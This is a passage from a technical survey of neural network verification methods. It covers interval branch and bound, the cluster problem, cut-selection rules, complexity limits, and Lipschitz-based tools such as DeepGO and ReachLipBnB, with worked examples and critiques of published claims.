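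A verifier can assume that the margin is zero or negative and work backwards through the layers to shrink the input box. If nothing is left of the box, it has proved the property. The kink in ReLU doesn't prevent this, because if ReLU(z) is at most 3, then z is at most 3, and if ReLU(z) is at least 1, then so is z. Activation splitting uses the same kind of step when fixing one neuron's state determines another's.

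### The cluster problem

A smooth function is almost flat near a minimizer, so its values in neighbouring boxes are only slightly above the minimum. With loose bounds, branch and bound cannot distinguish these boxes from the one containing the minimizer, and small boxes accumulate around it. Kearfott and Du (1993) analysed this for functions of one variable in *The Cluster Problem in Global Optimization*, and Du and Kearfott (1994) extended the analysis to several variables.

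Their argument compares two quantities. Let the boxes have width ε, and let λ > 0 be the smallest curvature of the function near the minimizer in any direction. A box that lies n boxes away has true values at least λ(nε)²/2 above the minimum. Its lower bound may be too low by as much as Kεᵅ. The search is sure to discard the box once the first quantity exceeds the second, which happens when

- n > √(2K/(λε)) for bounds of order 1
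- n > √(2K/λ) for bounds of order 2.

At order 1, the number of boxes in the cluster grows as the boxes shrink. At order 2, the number levels off. Above order 2, the search can eventually isolate the minimizer in a single box, unless the minimizer lies on a boundary between boxes.

When the search minimizes x² − x with the natural extension, it cannot discard a box of width ε whose left end is within √ε of the minimizer, 1/2. That leaves 9 boxes at width 1/16, 17 at width 1/64 and 33 at width 1/256. With the mean value form, only the two boxes that meet at 1/2 remain at every width.

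Du and Kearfott tested the prediction on the six-hump camel function, a standard two-variable problem with two global minimizers. They halved the box width four times, from about 0.1 to 0.006. With first-order bounds, the number of boxes left rose from 105 to 1,140, almost exactly doubling with each of the last three halvings, as the theory predicts for two variables. With the mean value form, the number stayed between 23 and 35.

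The number of boxes in the cluster grows exponentially with the number of variables, because the cluster extends in every direction. Second-order bounds do not necessarily prevent this. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) showed that the cluster's size also depends on the constant K. For second-order bounds and a minimizer at the centre of its box, one box is enough if K is at most λ/8. With ten variables, the paper's upper limit on the cluster is 21 boxes if K is at most λ/4, 201 if K is at most 3λ/8, and about 6.3 million at K = 4λ. These are worst-case limits, but they suggest that a tighter bounding method of the same order can make the cluster much smaller. If the minimizer instead lies on a corner shared by neighbouring boxes, 2ⁿ boxes contain it and the search can discard none of them.

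In verification, the margin limits the pile-up. If the smallest margin is m > 0, a box passes once its lower bound is less than m below the true minimum over that box, so the verifier never has to split further than that accuracy requires. As m approaches zero, the bounds must get tighter, just as they must in optimization when the tolerance shrinks. Wechsung and colleagues found that, for first-order bounds in n variables, the number of boxes in the cluster can grow in proportion to (1/tolerance)ⁿᐟ². For a smooth network with five inputs, a margin 100 times smaller could therefore require 100,000 times as many boxes.

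First-order bounds can work better for ReLU networks because the margin may rise linearly in every direction from a minimum at a kink, and a linear rise soon exceeds a first-order error. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, cite an earlier analysis by Wechsung showing that first-order bounds may suffice in this case. They also found conditions under which such bounds suffice for constrained problems, which is relevant to minima on the edge of an input box.

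But the margin doesn't always rise in every direction. Hjort and Rezine's network, which outputs the larger of x and y on the unit square, reaches its maximum of 1 along two whole edges. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.01, a margin of 0.01. Plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + s for every box of side s along the edge y = 1, so the verifier must cut that edge into 128 boxes. Neurify's relaxation is exact along the edge except in the box at the corner (1, 1), where six halvings of each side are enough. If the limit is 1.0001, plain intervals need 16,384 boxes along the edge, while the relaxation needs 13 halvings of each side at the corner.

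### Which side to cut

The oldest rule for choosing a cut is to halve the widest side of the box. Which side is widest depends on the units of measurement. In ACAS Xu property 3, the distance interval is 300 feet wide and the angle interval is 0.12 radians wide. In these units, the rule would halve the distance interval 12 times before halving the angle interval.

Kearfott and Novoa (1990) introduced a better rule in *INTBIS, a Portable Interval Newton/Bisection Package*, which presents a Fortran program that finds all solutions of a system of equations within a box by combining interval Newton steps with bisection. When the program bisects, it chooses roughly the variable along which the equations' values change most rapidly. Kearfott later called this the maximal smear scheme and reported that it works better than cutting the widest side. For a single function, a variable's smear value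 is the largest possible size of the slope along that variable, multiplied by the width of its interval. Changing the variable's units from feet to miles divides the width and multiplies the slope by the same number, so the choice stays the same.

After a first study of such rules (Ratz and Csendes, 1995), Csendes and Ratz tested four of them on 39 problems with 1 to 50 variables. They used the natural extension and the monotonicity test but no Newton steps. One problem, estimating five parameters in a simplified real-life model, accounted for most of the running time of the widest-side rule, so the table lists it separately.

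| Rule: cut the variable with the largest | All problems (seconds) | Parameter estimation | Other 38 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 19,027 | 18,343 | 683 |
| Spread of slopes × width | 1,958 | 1,379 | 579 |
| Smear value | 1,684 | 1,080 | 604 |
| Width relative to distance from zero | 213,183 | 30,843 | 182,340 |

The smear rule cut the total time by 91%, but by only 12% with the parameter problem excluded. The average reduction per problem was 6%. The choice of rule made only a moderate difference on about half the problems, and on one three-variable problem the smear rule took almost twice as long as cutting the widest side. Csendes and Ratz still judged it the best of the four rules, closely followed by the spread of slopes, and found no statistically significant difference between those two. The large gain on one hard problem is a reason to use the smear rule, but it gives little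 indication of how much the rule will help on another problem.

They also proved that the search shrinks its boxes to points exactly when the rule keeps cutting every variable. A rule based on the spread of slopes can fail this condition. For x₁ + x₂², the slope in x₁ is always 1, so its spread is zero and the rule never cuts x₁. The monotonicity test avoids the problem in this case by discarding the box.

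The same weakness matters for ReLU networks, whose slopes are constant wherever all neurons are stable. In ReluVal's steering example, the output is x + 2y throughout the box, so both spreads are zero and the rule ranks the inputs equally. The smear values are 2 for x and 8 for y, so the smear rule correctly ranks y first.

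## What theory says about the number of boxes

Repeatedly halving the input box will eventually prove any property whose smallest margin is positive. Wang and colleagues proved this for ReluVal, and their proof gives an upper limit on the number of boxes needed. This limit grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Activation splitting has a similar limit, and recent results in complexity theory make it unlikely that any method avoids such growth on every network.

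### Why halving finishes

Let w(X) be the width of the widest side of a box X, and let F(X) be the output range that interval arithmetic computes for it. The proof requires a constant L such that F(Y) is at most L·w(Y) wide for every box Y inside the original box. L is an interval version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output itself can change per unit change in the input.

Every ReLU network has such an L. A weighted sum is at most as wide as its widest input range times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ReLU never widens a range. Multiplying the largest such sum from each layer therefore gives a valid L. In ReluVal's steering example, the largest sums are 2 + 3 = 5 in the hidden layer and 1 + 1 = 2 at the output, so L = 10 will do. (Adding up the ranges exactly gives 7.)

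Now cut every input's interval into N equal pieces, compute F on each of the resulting small boxes, and combine the ranges. Wang and colleagues state that the excess width of the combined range is at most

2L·w(X)/N.

Each small box has width w(X)/N, so its computed range is at most L·w(X)/N wide. That range contains at least one true output, so both its ends lie within L·w(X)/N of a true output. The top of the combined range is the top of some small box's range, so it exceeds the true maximum by at most this amount. Similarly, the bottom falls below the true minimum by at most this amount, and the two errors add up to at most the limit. Wang and colleagues also show that ReluVal's equations never give a wider range than plain intervals, so the limit covers them too.

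A verifier needs only the lower end of the margin's range, so the factor of 2 drops out. If the smallest margin is m, the lower bound on every small box is at least m − L·w(X)/N, so the proof is complete once N exceeds L·w(X)/m. When m is zero, no N is large enough, which is why halving never finished on Hjort and Rezine's network with the limit set at exactly 1.

Wang and colleagues expect faster convergence on stable networks because these have low Lipschitz constants. But L is a property of the interval calculation and can be much larger than the network's own Lipschitz constant. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but L is 2. On [−1, 1], plain interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1], and after a cut at zero the right half still gives [−1, 1]. This example also contradicts the paper's stronger claim that N pieces make the overestimation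 at least N times smaller, although the upper bound on the overestimation does shrink that fast.

### N pieces per input make Nᵈ boxes

The formula that Wang and colleagues print for the combined range has an error that makes the method seem to need fewer boxes than it does. It joins the ranges of only N boxes, the first made from the first piece of every input, the second from the second piece of every input, and so on. These boxes lie along the diagonal of the region and miss nearly all of it. For the function x₁ − x₂ on the unit square, each diagonal box gives the range [−1/N, 1/N], but the true range is [−1, 1], so the formula as printed is unsound.

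A full subdivision combines every piece of each input with every piece of the others, so d inputs produce Nᵈ boxes. The theorem Wang and colleagues cite, Theorem 6.1 of the textbook *Introduction to Interval Analysis* (Moore, Kearfott and Cloud, 2009), takes the union over all of these boxes. Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, restate the textbook's definition in this way and give a computer-checked proof of the 2L·w(X)/N limit. Their proof covers functions of one input, where N pieces are N boxes and the slip makes no difference. The slip doesn't affect ReluVal either, because the two halves it splits a box into always cover that box.

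With the corrected count, a proof needs at most about

(L·w(X)/m)ᵈ

boxes. Suppose L·w(X) is 50 times the smallest margin. Then 51 pieces per input are enough, which makes 2,601 boxes for two inputs and about 345 million for five. A verifier that only halves intervals would go to 64 pieces, or six halvings of each input, and end with about a billion boxes for five inputs. If the margin were half as large, the limit for five inputs would be 32 times higher. The centred forms that Alefeld and Rokne studied would need only about the square root of N pieces per input on a smooth function, but they lose this advantage at the kinks of a ReLU network.

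These figures assume that the whole region must be cut into the finest boxes. An actual search stops cutting a box as soon as its bound is positive, so it leaves large boxes wherever the margin is wide. The formula therefore can't show that input splitting is slow on a given problem. To show that, we need an example where every branch of the search goes deep.

### A crease that defeats interval bounds

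The two-neuron network from the first section provides one if we give it more inputs. The calculation below has no published source, but it uses nothing beyond addition. Let s = x₁ + … + x_d, with every input in [−1, 1], and let

f = −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = −|s|.

The minimum of f is −d, at the two corners where the inputs are all 1 or all −1. The task is to prove f > −(d + δ) for some δ between 0 and d, so the smallest margin is δ.

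For any box that the search reaches, let c be the value of s at its centre and h the sum of the half-widths of its sides, so that s ranges over [c − h, c + h]. If this range includes both signs, the box straddles the crease s = 0. Interval arithmetic then bounds the two neurons by c + h and h − c, which gives a lower bound of −2h on f wherever the box lies. The box passes only if h is less than (d + δ)/2.

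At the start, h equals d. Halving one input's interval lowers h by half of that interval's half-width, so by at most 1/2. Getting h below (d + δ)/2 therefore takes more than d − δ cuts.

A box could also pass by moving entirely to one side of the crease, where the interval bound is exact, but that takes too many cuts as well. Each cut shifts c by exactly as much as it lowers h. After at most d − δ cuts, c is less than d/2 from zero and h is more than d/2, so every box at that depth still straddles the crease and every branch of the search has to go deeper.

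For δ = 0.5 this means at least d cuts on every branch, and cutting each input once is enough:

| Inputs | Boxes with interval bounds | Cases with activation splitting | Splits with linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| 784 | 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶ | 2 | 0 |

The first row is the earlier example at half the scale. A large margin doesn't help much. With 784 inputs and δ = 392, half the size of the true minimum, every branch still needs 393 cuts.

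Activation splitting needs two cases for any d, because the state of one neuron determines that of the other. ReluVal's equations do no better than plain intervals here, since both neurons are unstable in every box that straddles the crease. Linear relaxation proves the property without splitting, as it did with two inputs. The 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes therefore result from combining input splitting with a bounding method that doesn't track how the two neurons are related.

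### How many on/off patterns can occur

Activation splitting looks just as bad on paper, with up to 2ᵏ cases for k unstable neurons. But when a network has few inputs, most of these cases contradict themselves. A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on along a line if there are two inputs, along a plane if there are three, and along a hyperplane in general. By a standard result in geometry, n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

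C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. All inputs inside a region share one on/off pattern, so this is also the largest number of patterns, apart from ties on the hyperplanes themselves. For a layer of 50 neurons, the size used in ACAS Xu, the formula gives:

| Inputs | Most patterns for 50 neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
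| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 13.4 billion |
| 50 or more | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ |

Inside each region the first layer is linear, so the neurons of the second layer also switch on along hyperplanes and divide the region further. Every later layer does the same, so the limits on the number of regions each layer can create multiply. An ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers, can therefore have at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸ activation patterns, compared with 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, if its 300 neurons could be on or off in every combination.

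A verifier benefits only if it detects the contradictory cases early. Suppose it fixes neurons layer by layer and uses a linear program to discard each case that no input satisfies. Every remaining case then contains at least one activation pattern that occurs for some input. With P such patterns and k unstable neurons, the search makes at most k·P splits.

Both limits have d in the exponent, although people describe input splitting as exponential in the inputs and activation splitting as exponential in the neurons. Each input multiplies the box limit by L·w(X)/m and the pattern limit by roughly n for every hidden layer. A smaller margin m raises only the box limit. Adding neurons raises the pattern limit directly and can also raise the box limit, because L is a product over the layers and tends to grow with their size.

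### Can any method escape the exponent?

Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete allows the number of inputs, d, to grow with the network, so it leaves open whether the problem becomes easy when d is small. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) answer much of this question in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

An algorithm that lists the regions can verify a network in polynomial time when the input dimension d and the number of hidden layers h are fixed. It starts with the whole input space, cuts it along the first layer's hyperplanes, cuts each region again for each later layer, and discards pieces without volume. It then checks the property on each final region by solving one linear program per output constraint. With at most n neurons per hidden layer, the running time is n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the number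 of bits needed to write the problem down.

A polynomial running time can still grow quickly, though. With five inputs and one hidden layer, the exponent is 5, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the running time by 32. With six hidden layers, the exponent is 30. It would be much better if the number of inputs, d, affected only a multiplier, as in 2ᵈ times a fixed power of the network's size. Complexity theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm of this kind for a related question, whether a single ReLU layer ever sends two different inputs to the same output. Its multiplier is (d + 1)ᵈ, or 7,776 for five inputs.

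Verification almost certainly has no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm in the input dimension d. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer, which is the standard evidence against such an algorithm. They also proved a sharper result that assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. If the conjecture is true, any algorithm's running time includes the network's size raised to a power that grows in proportion to d.

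Their proof turns a graph problem into a network. The graph's nodes have k colours, and the problem is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. The network gets one input per colour:

1. Every node receives a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum (1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 would do for five nodes). Setting an input to a node's number selects that node.
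2. For each node, three ReLUs form a narrow spike that rises from 0 to 1 at the node's number and falls back to 0 within a distance of 1/8.
3. For each edge, three more ReLUs form a ridge of height 1 where the two inputs add up to the sum for that edge.
4. The output adds up all the spikes and ridges. It reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k nodes exist, and otherwise stays at least 1 below that.

A fast algorithm for finding the network's maximum would therefore solve the graph problem quickly. The maximum is taken over all possible inputs, but the spikes all lie in a bounded range, so the argument also works for an input box.

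Because of the gap of 1 in the last step, a verifier can show that the k nodes don't exist by proving that the output stays below the halfway point, with a margin of at least 1/2. The hardness therefore doesn't come from vanishing margins. The box width and L for these networks are polynomial in the size of the graph, so L·w(X)/m is too. Plain halving with interval arithmetic then needs a number of boxes whose exponent is proportional to d, and Froese and colleagues showed that this growth is unavoidable. On these networks, the crudest form of input splitting is as good as any method can be, apart from the constant in the exponent.

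A better bounding method doesn't remove the growth either, as the spikes themselves illustrate. Put one spike at zero for each of d inputs in [−1, 1] and try to prove that their sum, which is at most d, stays below d + 1. Linear relaxation bounds a single spike by 8 on the whole interval and by exactly 1 on each half. A box that touches the origin and still has one uncut input gets a bound of at least 8 + (d − 1), which is too high. The verifier must therefore halve every input around the origin, and that takes 2ᵈ boxes. Splitting on the neurons that switch at zero makes the same cuts and produces as many cases. (A person would bound each spike separately and finish at once, since the inputs don't interact.)

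Froese and colleagues showed that verification stays NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. Each layer can fold the input interval in half, which can double both the number of linear pieces and L. Each time L doubles, input splitting needs twice as many subintervals. A small d therefore favors input splitting only if the network is also fairly shallow or its slopes stay moderate.

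### How far trained networks are from the worst case

Training is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a graph in spikes. There is also some evidence that ordinary networks have far fewer linear regions than they could. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that for randomly initialized networks of any depth, the average number of patterns is bounded by the number of neurons raised to the power d. In their experiments, the count stayed close to this bound during training, even on memorization tasks meant to increase it. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the bound is 2.4 trillion, a tiny fraction of the 10³⁸ patterns that are geometrically possible. But it applies to the average over random networks, so it doesn't limit the count for any particular ACAS Xu network.

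Even an exact count of patterns would be a poor guide to running time, because a verifier rarely checks them all. A good bound settles a whole group of patterns at once. On the ACAS Xu networks that it finished, Reluplex needed over 60 times as many splits per network for property 1 as for property 4, although all the networks have the same number of inputs, neurons and layers and therefore the same worst-case pattern count.

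The box count at least depends on the size of the region and the margin, which differ between properties. But nobody knows the smallest margin until verification finishes, and L is the product of each layer's worst case, so the formula can't predict running time either.

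## Lipschitz bounds and global optimization over the input region

Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation follow the input ranges through every layer. A Lipschitz method instead runs the network at selected inputs and combines the results with L, which here is a Lipschitz constant of the margin f, not of the interval calculation. If f is 3 at some input and L is 2, then f is positive at every input less than 1.5 away, so one run of the network proves the property for all of them.

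### Two values and a slope limit

With a single input, this idea gives the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm, named after two authors who published it separately in 1972. Suppose the verifier has evaluated f at both ends of an interval [a, b]. Since f can fall no faster than L from either end, every x in between satisfies

f(x) ≥ f(a) − L(x − a) and f(x) ≥ f(b) − L(b − x).

The first line slopes down to the right and the second slopes down to the left. The combined bound is lowest where they cross, at

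x* = (a + b)/2 + (f(a) − f(b))/(2L).

Substituting x* into either line gives the lower bound for the whole interval:

(f(a) + f(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

If this is not positive, the algorithm evaluates f at x* and splits the interval there. Take f(x) = |x − 1| + 1/2 on [0, 4], which a network with two ReLUs can compute. Its steepest slope is 1, but suppose the verifier has only the looser bound L = 2.

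| Interval | f at the two ends | Lower bound | Next cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 4] | 1.5 and 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| [0, 1.5] | 1.5 and 1 | −0.25 | 0.875 |
| [1.5, 4] | 1 and 3.5 | −0.25 | 2.125 |
| [0, 0.875] | 1.5 and 0.625 | 0.1875 | none |
| [0.875, 1.5] | 0.625 and 1 | 0.1875 | none |
| [1.5, 2.125] | 1 and 1.625 | 0.6875 | none |
| [2.125, 4] | 1.625 and 3.5 | 0.6875 | none |

Three cuts and five evaluations prove that f is positive. The two parts created by a cut get the same bound, halfway between the old bound and the value of f at the cut. With L = 1, the first bound would have been 0.5, the exact minimum, and the proof would have needed no cuts.

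### From intervals to boxes

With several inputs, each evaluation gives a cone instead of a pair of lines, and finding the lowest point among many cones is a hard problem in itself. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, compare it to computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to the nearest of a set of points. A cheaper method evaluates each box once, at its centre c. If r is the box's radius (half its diagonal), then everywhere in the box

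f(x) ≥ f(c) − L·r.

A box passes once r is less than f(c)/L, so boxes can stay large where the margin is wide. Bachoc and colleagues turned this observation into a precise count. Restated for a minimum over d inputs, the number of evaluations needed to find it and certify it to within ε is nearly proportional to the integral of

1/(f(x) − min f + ε)ᵈ

over the region. A search that cuts boxes as described achieves this count, and no method that knows only L and the values of f can do much better, unless L is very close to the function's own Lipschitz constant.

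By this measure, a constant function is the hardest to certify. One evaluation gives its minimum, but proving that the function doesn't dip between the evaluated points takes about (L/ε)ᵈ evaluations. If f rises steadily in every direction from a single minimum, as it can at a ReLU kink, the integral grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) found that, in favourable cases, the number of evaluations the original algorithm needs to find the minimum also grows logarithmically in 1/ε.

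### DeepGO's nested searches

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, brought Lipschitz search to network verification with their tool DeepGO. It computes the smallest and largest values of a chosen function of the outputs, such as the confidence in one label. The method requires the network to have a Lipschitz constant. Earlier work had shown that ReLU and max-pooling layers have one, and Ruan and colleagues show the same for sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers. For a sigmoid layer with weights W, they give the bound ½‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a distance. This bound is valid but twice as large as necessary, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4.

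DeepGO handles several inputs by nesting one-dimensional searches. With two inputs, it defines

φ(x₁) = the minimum of f(x₁, x₂) over x₂

and runs the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm on φ, which can change no faster than f does. Each evaluation of φ is a complete search over x₂. A third input adds another level of searches inside that one.

The inner searches are approximate, so their errors carry over to the outer search. If the inner search is accurate to within ε₂ and the outer one stops when its upper and lower bounds are ε₁ apart, the final bounds can be wrong by at most ε₁ + ε₂. The error therefore grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

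The running time grows much faster. If every search takes 20 evaluations, plain nesting runs the network 400 times for two inputs and 25.6 billion times for eight. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive version that keeps all the one-dimensional searches open and always continues the most promising one, which should avoid many of these evaluations.

They classify the problem as NP-complete in the number of inputs varied, in contrast to methods whose difficulty depends on the number of neurons, and they describe DeepGO's performance as independent of network size. The claim about performance holds only if L stays moderate. A one-dimensional search can require a number of evaluations proportional to L(b − a)/ε, and L can double with every layer, as in the folding networks of the previous section. Each evaluation also takes longer on a larger network.

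The main speed test used networks with two inputs, each ranging over [0, 10]. It compared the method with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, a tool that combines local search with mixed-integer programming.

| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
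| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues report an average speedup of 36 times over SHERLOCK, but nearly all of it comes from the last two of the six networks. On the other four, DeepGO was between 1.4 and 5 times as fast. They took the other tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper and trained their own networks on its data, so the tools didn't verify identical networks. DeepGO also ran on weaker hardware, a laptop rather than the 23-core workstation used for the other tools. The table supports the claim that the number of neurons has little effect on DeepGO's running time, since DeepGO was faster on the network with 1,000 neurons than on either network with 500.

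The other experiments used seven convolutional networks with up to 19 layers, trained to recognize handwritten digits in images of 14 × 14 pixels. DeepGO varied eight pixels over their full range and kept the other 188 fixed. For one picture of a zero, the confidence in "zero" stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%. No other label could exceed 25.64%, so the classification was safe. For a picture of a nine, changing eight pixels could reduce another network's confidence to 1.8%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concludes that DeepGO can handle state-of-the-art networks but is limited by the number of inputs it varies. DeepGO is better suited to regions described by one or two numbers, such as the angle of an image's rotation.

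### When the slope limit is only an estimate

A smaller L means fewer evaluations, so Ruan and colleagues propose estimating L during the search. They multiply the steepest slope seen so far between neighbouring points by a factor η greater than 1. They argue that the observed slopes approach the true maximum slope as the number of points goes to infinity, so the estimate eventually exceeds that maximum.

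This does not make the result sound. Suppose f(x) = 1 + x/4 on [0, 4], except for a narrow dip to −1 at x = 3 that begins and ends within 0.1 of that point. A few extra ReLUs are enough to build the dip. With η = 2, the search goes as follows:

1. It evaluates f(0) = 1 and f(4) = 2. The slope between them is 0.25, so the estimate of L is 0.5.
2. The lower bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A verifier that needs only the sign would stop here and report a proof.
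3. A search for the minimum continues with x = 1, 0.25 and 1.75. All these points lie on the straight line, so the estimate doesn't change.
4. The lower bound is now 0.97 and the smallest value found is 1. With the tolerance of 0.05 that DeepGO used on the digit networks, the search stops.

The true minimum is −1. Running the search for longer wouldn't find it, because the computed lower bound on the interval [1.75, 4] is 1.16. That exceeds the value of 1 found at x = 0, so the search never returns to the interval. The convergence argument assumes that the evaluated points eventually fill the whole region, but if L is too small, the search can leave part of the region unexplored forever.

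*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same estimate and so has the same problem, which may be unavoidable for methods that use only the network's outputs. Bachoc and colleagues take their lower bound as a sign that an algorithm cannot both certify its answer and adapt to an unknown L. The safe alternative is to compute L from the weights. For a related search over images, Kwiatkowska and Zhang require a constant known to be at least as large as the true one. DeepGO is also sound with such a constant, but it would probably be slower. If its published times depend on the estimate, they show how quickly it finds a likely minimum but are less informative about how long a proof would take.

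### ReachLipBnB

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses the box bound f(c) − L·r with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant L, computed by LipSDP. LipSDP describes each activation function only by its smallest and largest slopes, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU. It solves a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices, to find an L that is valid for every combination of slopes in those ranges. Because LipSDP analyzes all layers together, this L can be much lower than the product of separate Lipschitz bounds for each layer.

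ReachLipBnB first bounds each neuron's input over the starting box, which narrows the slope ranges of neurons that are always on or always off. It then computes one Lipschitz constant for each output direction of interest and reuses it for every smaller box, which is sound because a Lipschitz constant for a box also holds in any part of it. Each new box requires only one run of the network at its centre, without propagating bounds through the layers.

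In each round, the tool takes up to 512 boxes with the lowest bounds and cuts each across its longest side, which reduces the radius the most. It stops when the upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within a tolerance ε of each other, or as soon as they determine the minimum's sign.

The first test was a robotic arm, with a network that has two inputs and 50 hidden neurons. The other two were closed loops, in which a network controls a moving system and the tool bounds where the system can be after each time step. One was a quadrotor with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, starting from a box at most 0.1 wide. The other was a double integrator, a simple system with a position and a velocity, controlled by a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Entesari and colleagues give these times for five steps of the double integrator:

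| Version | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 s, 1,100 branches | 1.20 s, 4,300 branches | 1.52 s, 8,800 branches |
| Each box bounded through four smaller ones | 1.06 s, 500 branches | 1.57 s, 2,300 branches | 2.38 s, 5,200 branches |
| Network trained for a lower L | 0.95 s, 200 branches | 1.06 s, 1,500 branches | 1.23 s, 2,900 branches |

Two earlier closed-loop tools took 0.89 and 2.01 seconds, so ReachLipBnB was competitive but not clearly faster. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller increased the number of branches only eightfold, compared with a worst case of 10,000-fold for two inputs. The extra 7,700 branches added about half a second, which suggests that roughly 0.9 seconds of every run went into work that doesn't depend on the number of branches, such as computing the 20 Lipschitz constants. The extra bounding in the second row reduced the number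 of branches but increased the total time. Because these networks are so small, the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on networks the size of ACAS Xu.

### Global and per-box constants

A constant for the starting box must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in it. A smaller box can have a lower constant, especially in a ReLU network, where the slope depends only on which neurons are on. The verifier allows an unstable neuron any slope from 0 to 1, so L must cover the worst combination of these slopes. Stabilizing a neuron fixes its slope and rules out many of those combinations. When all neurons are stable, the network is linear on the box and L is the length of its gradient, the vector of slopes in each input.

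The steering network from ReluVal illustrates the difference. Its output is ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), which must not exceed 20 for x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The output at the centre of this region is 11, and the distance from the centre to a corner is √5.

| What the verifier uses | L | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| The product of each layer's largest stretching factor | 5.46 | 23.2 |
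| The steepest slope if either neuron may be on or off | 3.61 | 19.1 |
| The slope with both neurons on | 2.24 | 16 |

Only the first constant fails to prove the property. The last gives the true maximum.

Recomputing L for every box would improve ReachLipBnB's bounds, but solving a semidefinite program each time would lose the advantage of bounds that are quick to compute. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is harder still. *ExLipBaB* (2026) does this for piecewise linear networks by running its own branch and bound over the linear pieces to find the steepest. Interval arithmetic on the slopes is faster but gives a looser bound. ReluVal already computes such slope ranges to choose its cuts.

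### What a single constant leaves out

The Lipschitz bound in the steering example matched the true maximum of 16 partly by luck. The output is x + 2y, so its gradient (1, 2) points along the diagonal of the box, which has half-widths 1 and 2. If x ranges over [3, 7] and y over [2, 4] instead, the centre, the radius and L are unchanged, so the Lipschitz bound is still 16, but the true maximum is 15.

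The loss can be much larger, because L measures how steep the function is but not in which direction. Suppose the output equals x₁, and the box is 0.02 wide in x₁ and 2 wide in x₂. The output varies by at most 0.01 from its central value, but the Lipschitz bound allows a variation of about 1, which is about 100 times larger. A method that always cuts the longest side would halve the box along x₂ seven times, producing 128 boxes, before it cut along x₁, the only input that affects the output.

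A separate limit Lᵢ for each input avoids most of this loss. If rᵢ is the half-width of the box in input i, the bound becomes

f(c) − (L₁r₁ + … + L_d r_d).

Computing slope ranges for each box makes the Lipschitz bound essentially the mean value form from global optimization, which is exact on any box where the network is linear.

Linear relaxation also keeps the direction, since its bound is a linear function of the inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a verifier based on linear relaxation, describes how the tool fits this function more closely by recomputing it for each smaller box. If every ReLU is stable on a box, the relaxation is exact and the search can stop splitting that box. A Lipschitz bound with one fixed constant can be off by up to L·r on every box, including boxes where the network is linear. Where the margin is about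 0.01 and L is 2.24, a search using this bound must shrink the radius to about 0.0045, even with no kink nearby.

Lipschitz bounds make up for this with their generality. They require no relaxation for softmax, max pooling or an unusual activation function, and they can cover a system that combines a network with a physical model. They can also cover a black box that the verifier can run but not inspect, provided someone supplies a trustworthy L, because samples alone cannot establish one. That L could come, for example, from a component designed to have a limited slope.

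### Curvature bounds

Recent work keeps the idea of evaluating the centre of each box but also uses the slopes there. If H limits how fast the gradient can change, and gᵢ is the slope in input i at the centre, then

f(x) ≥ f(c) − (|g₁|r₁ + … + |g_d|r_d) − ½Hr².

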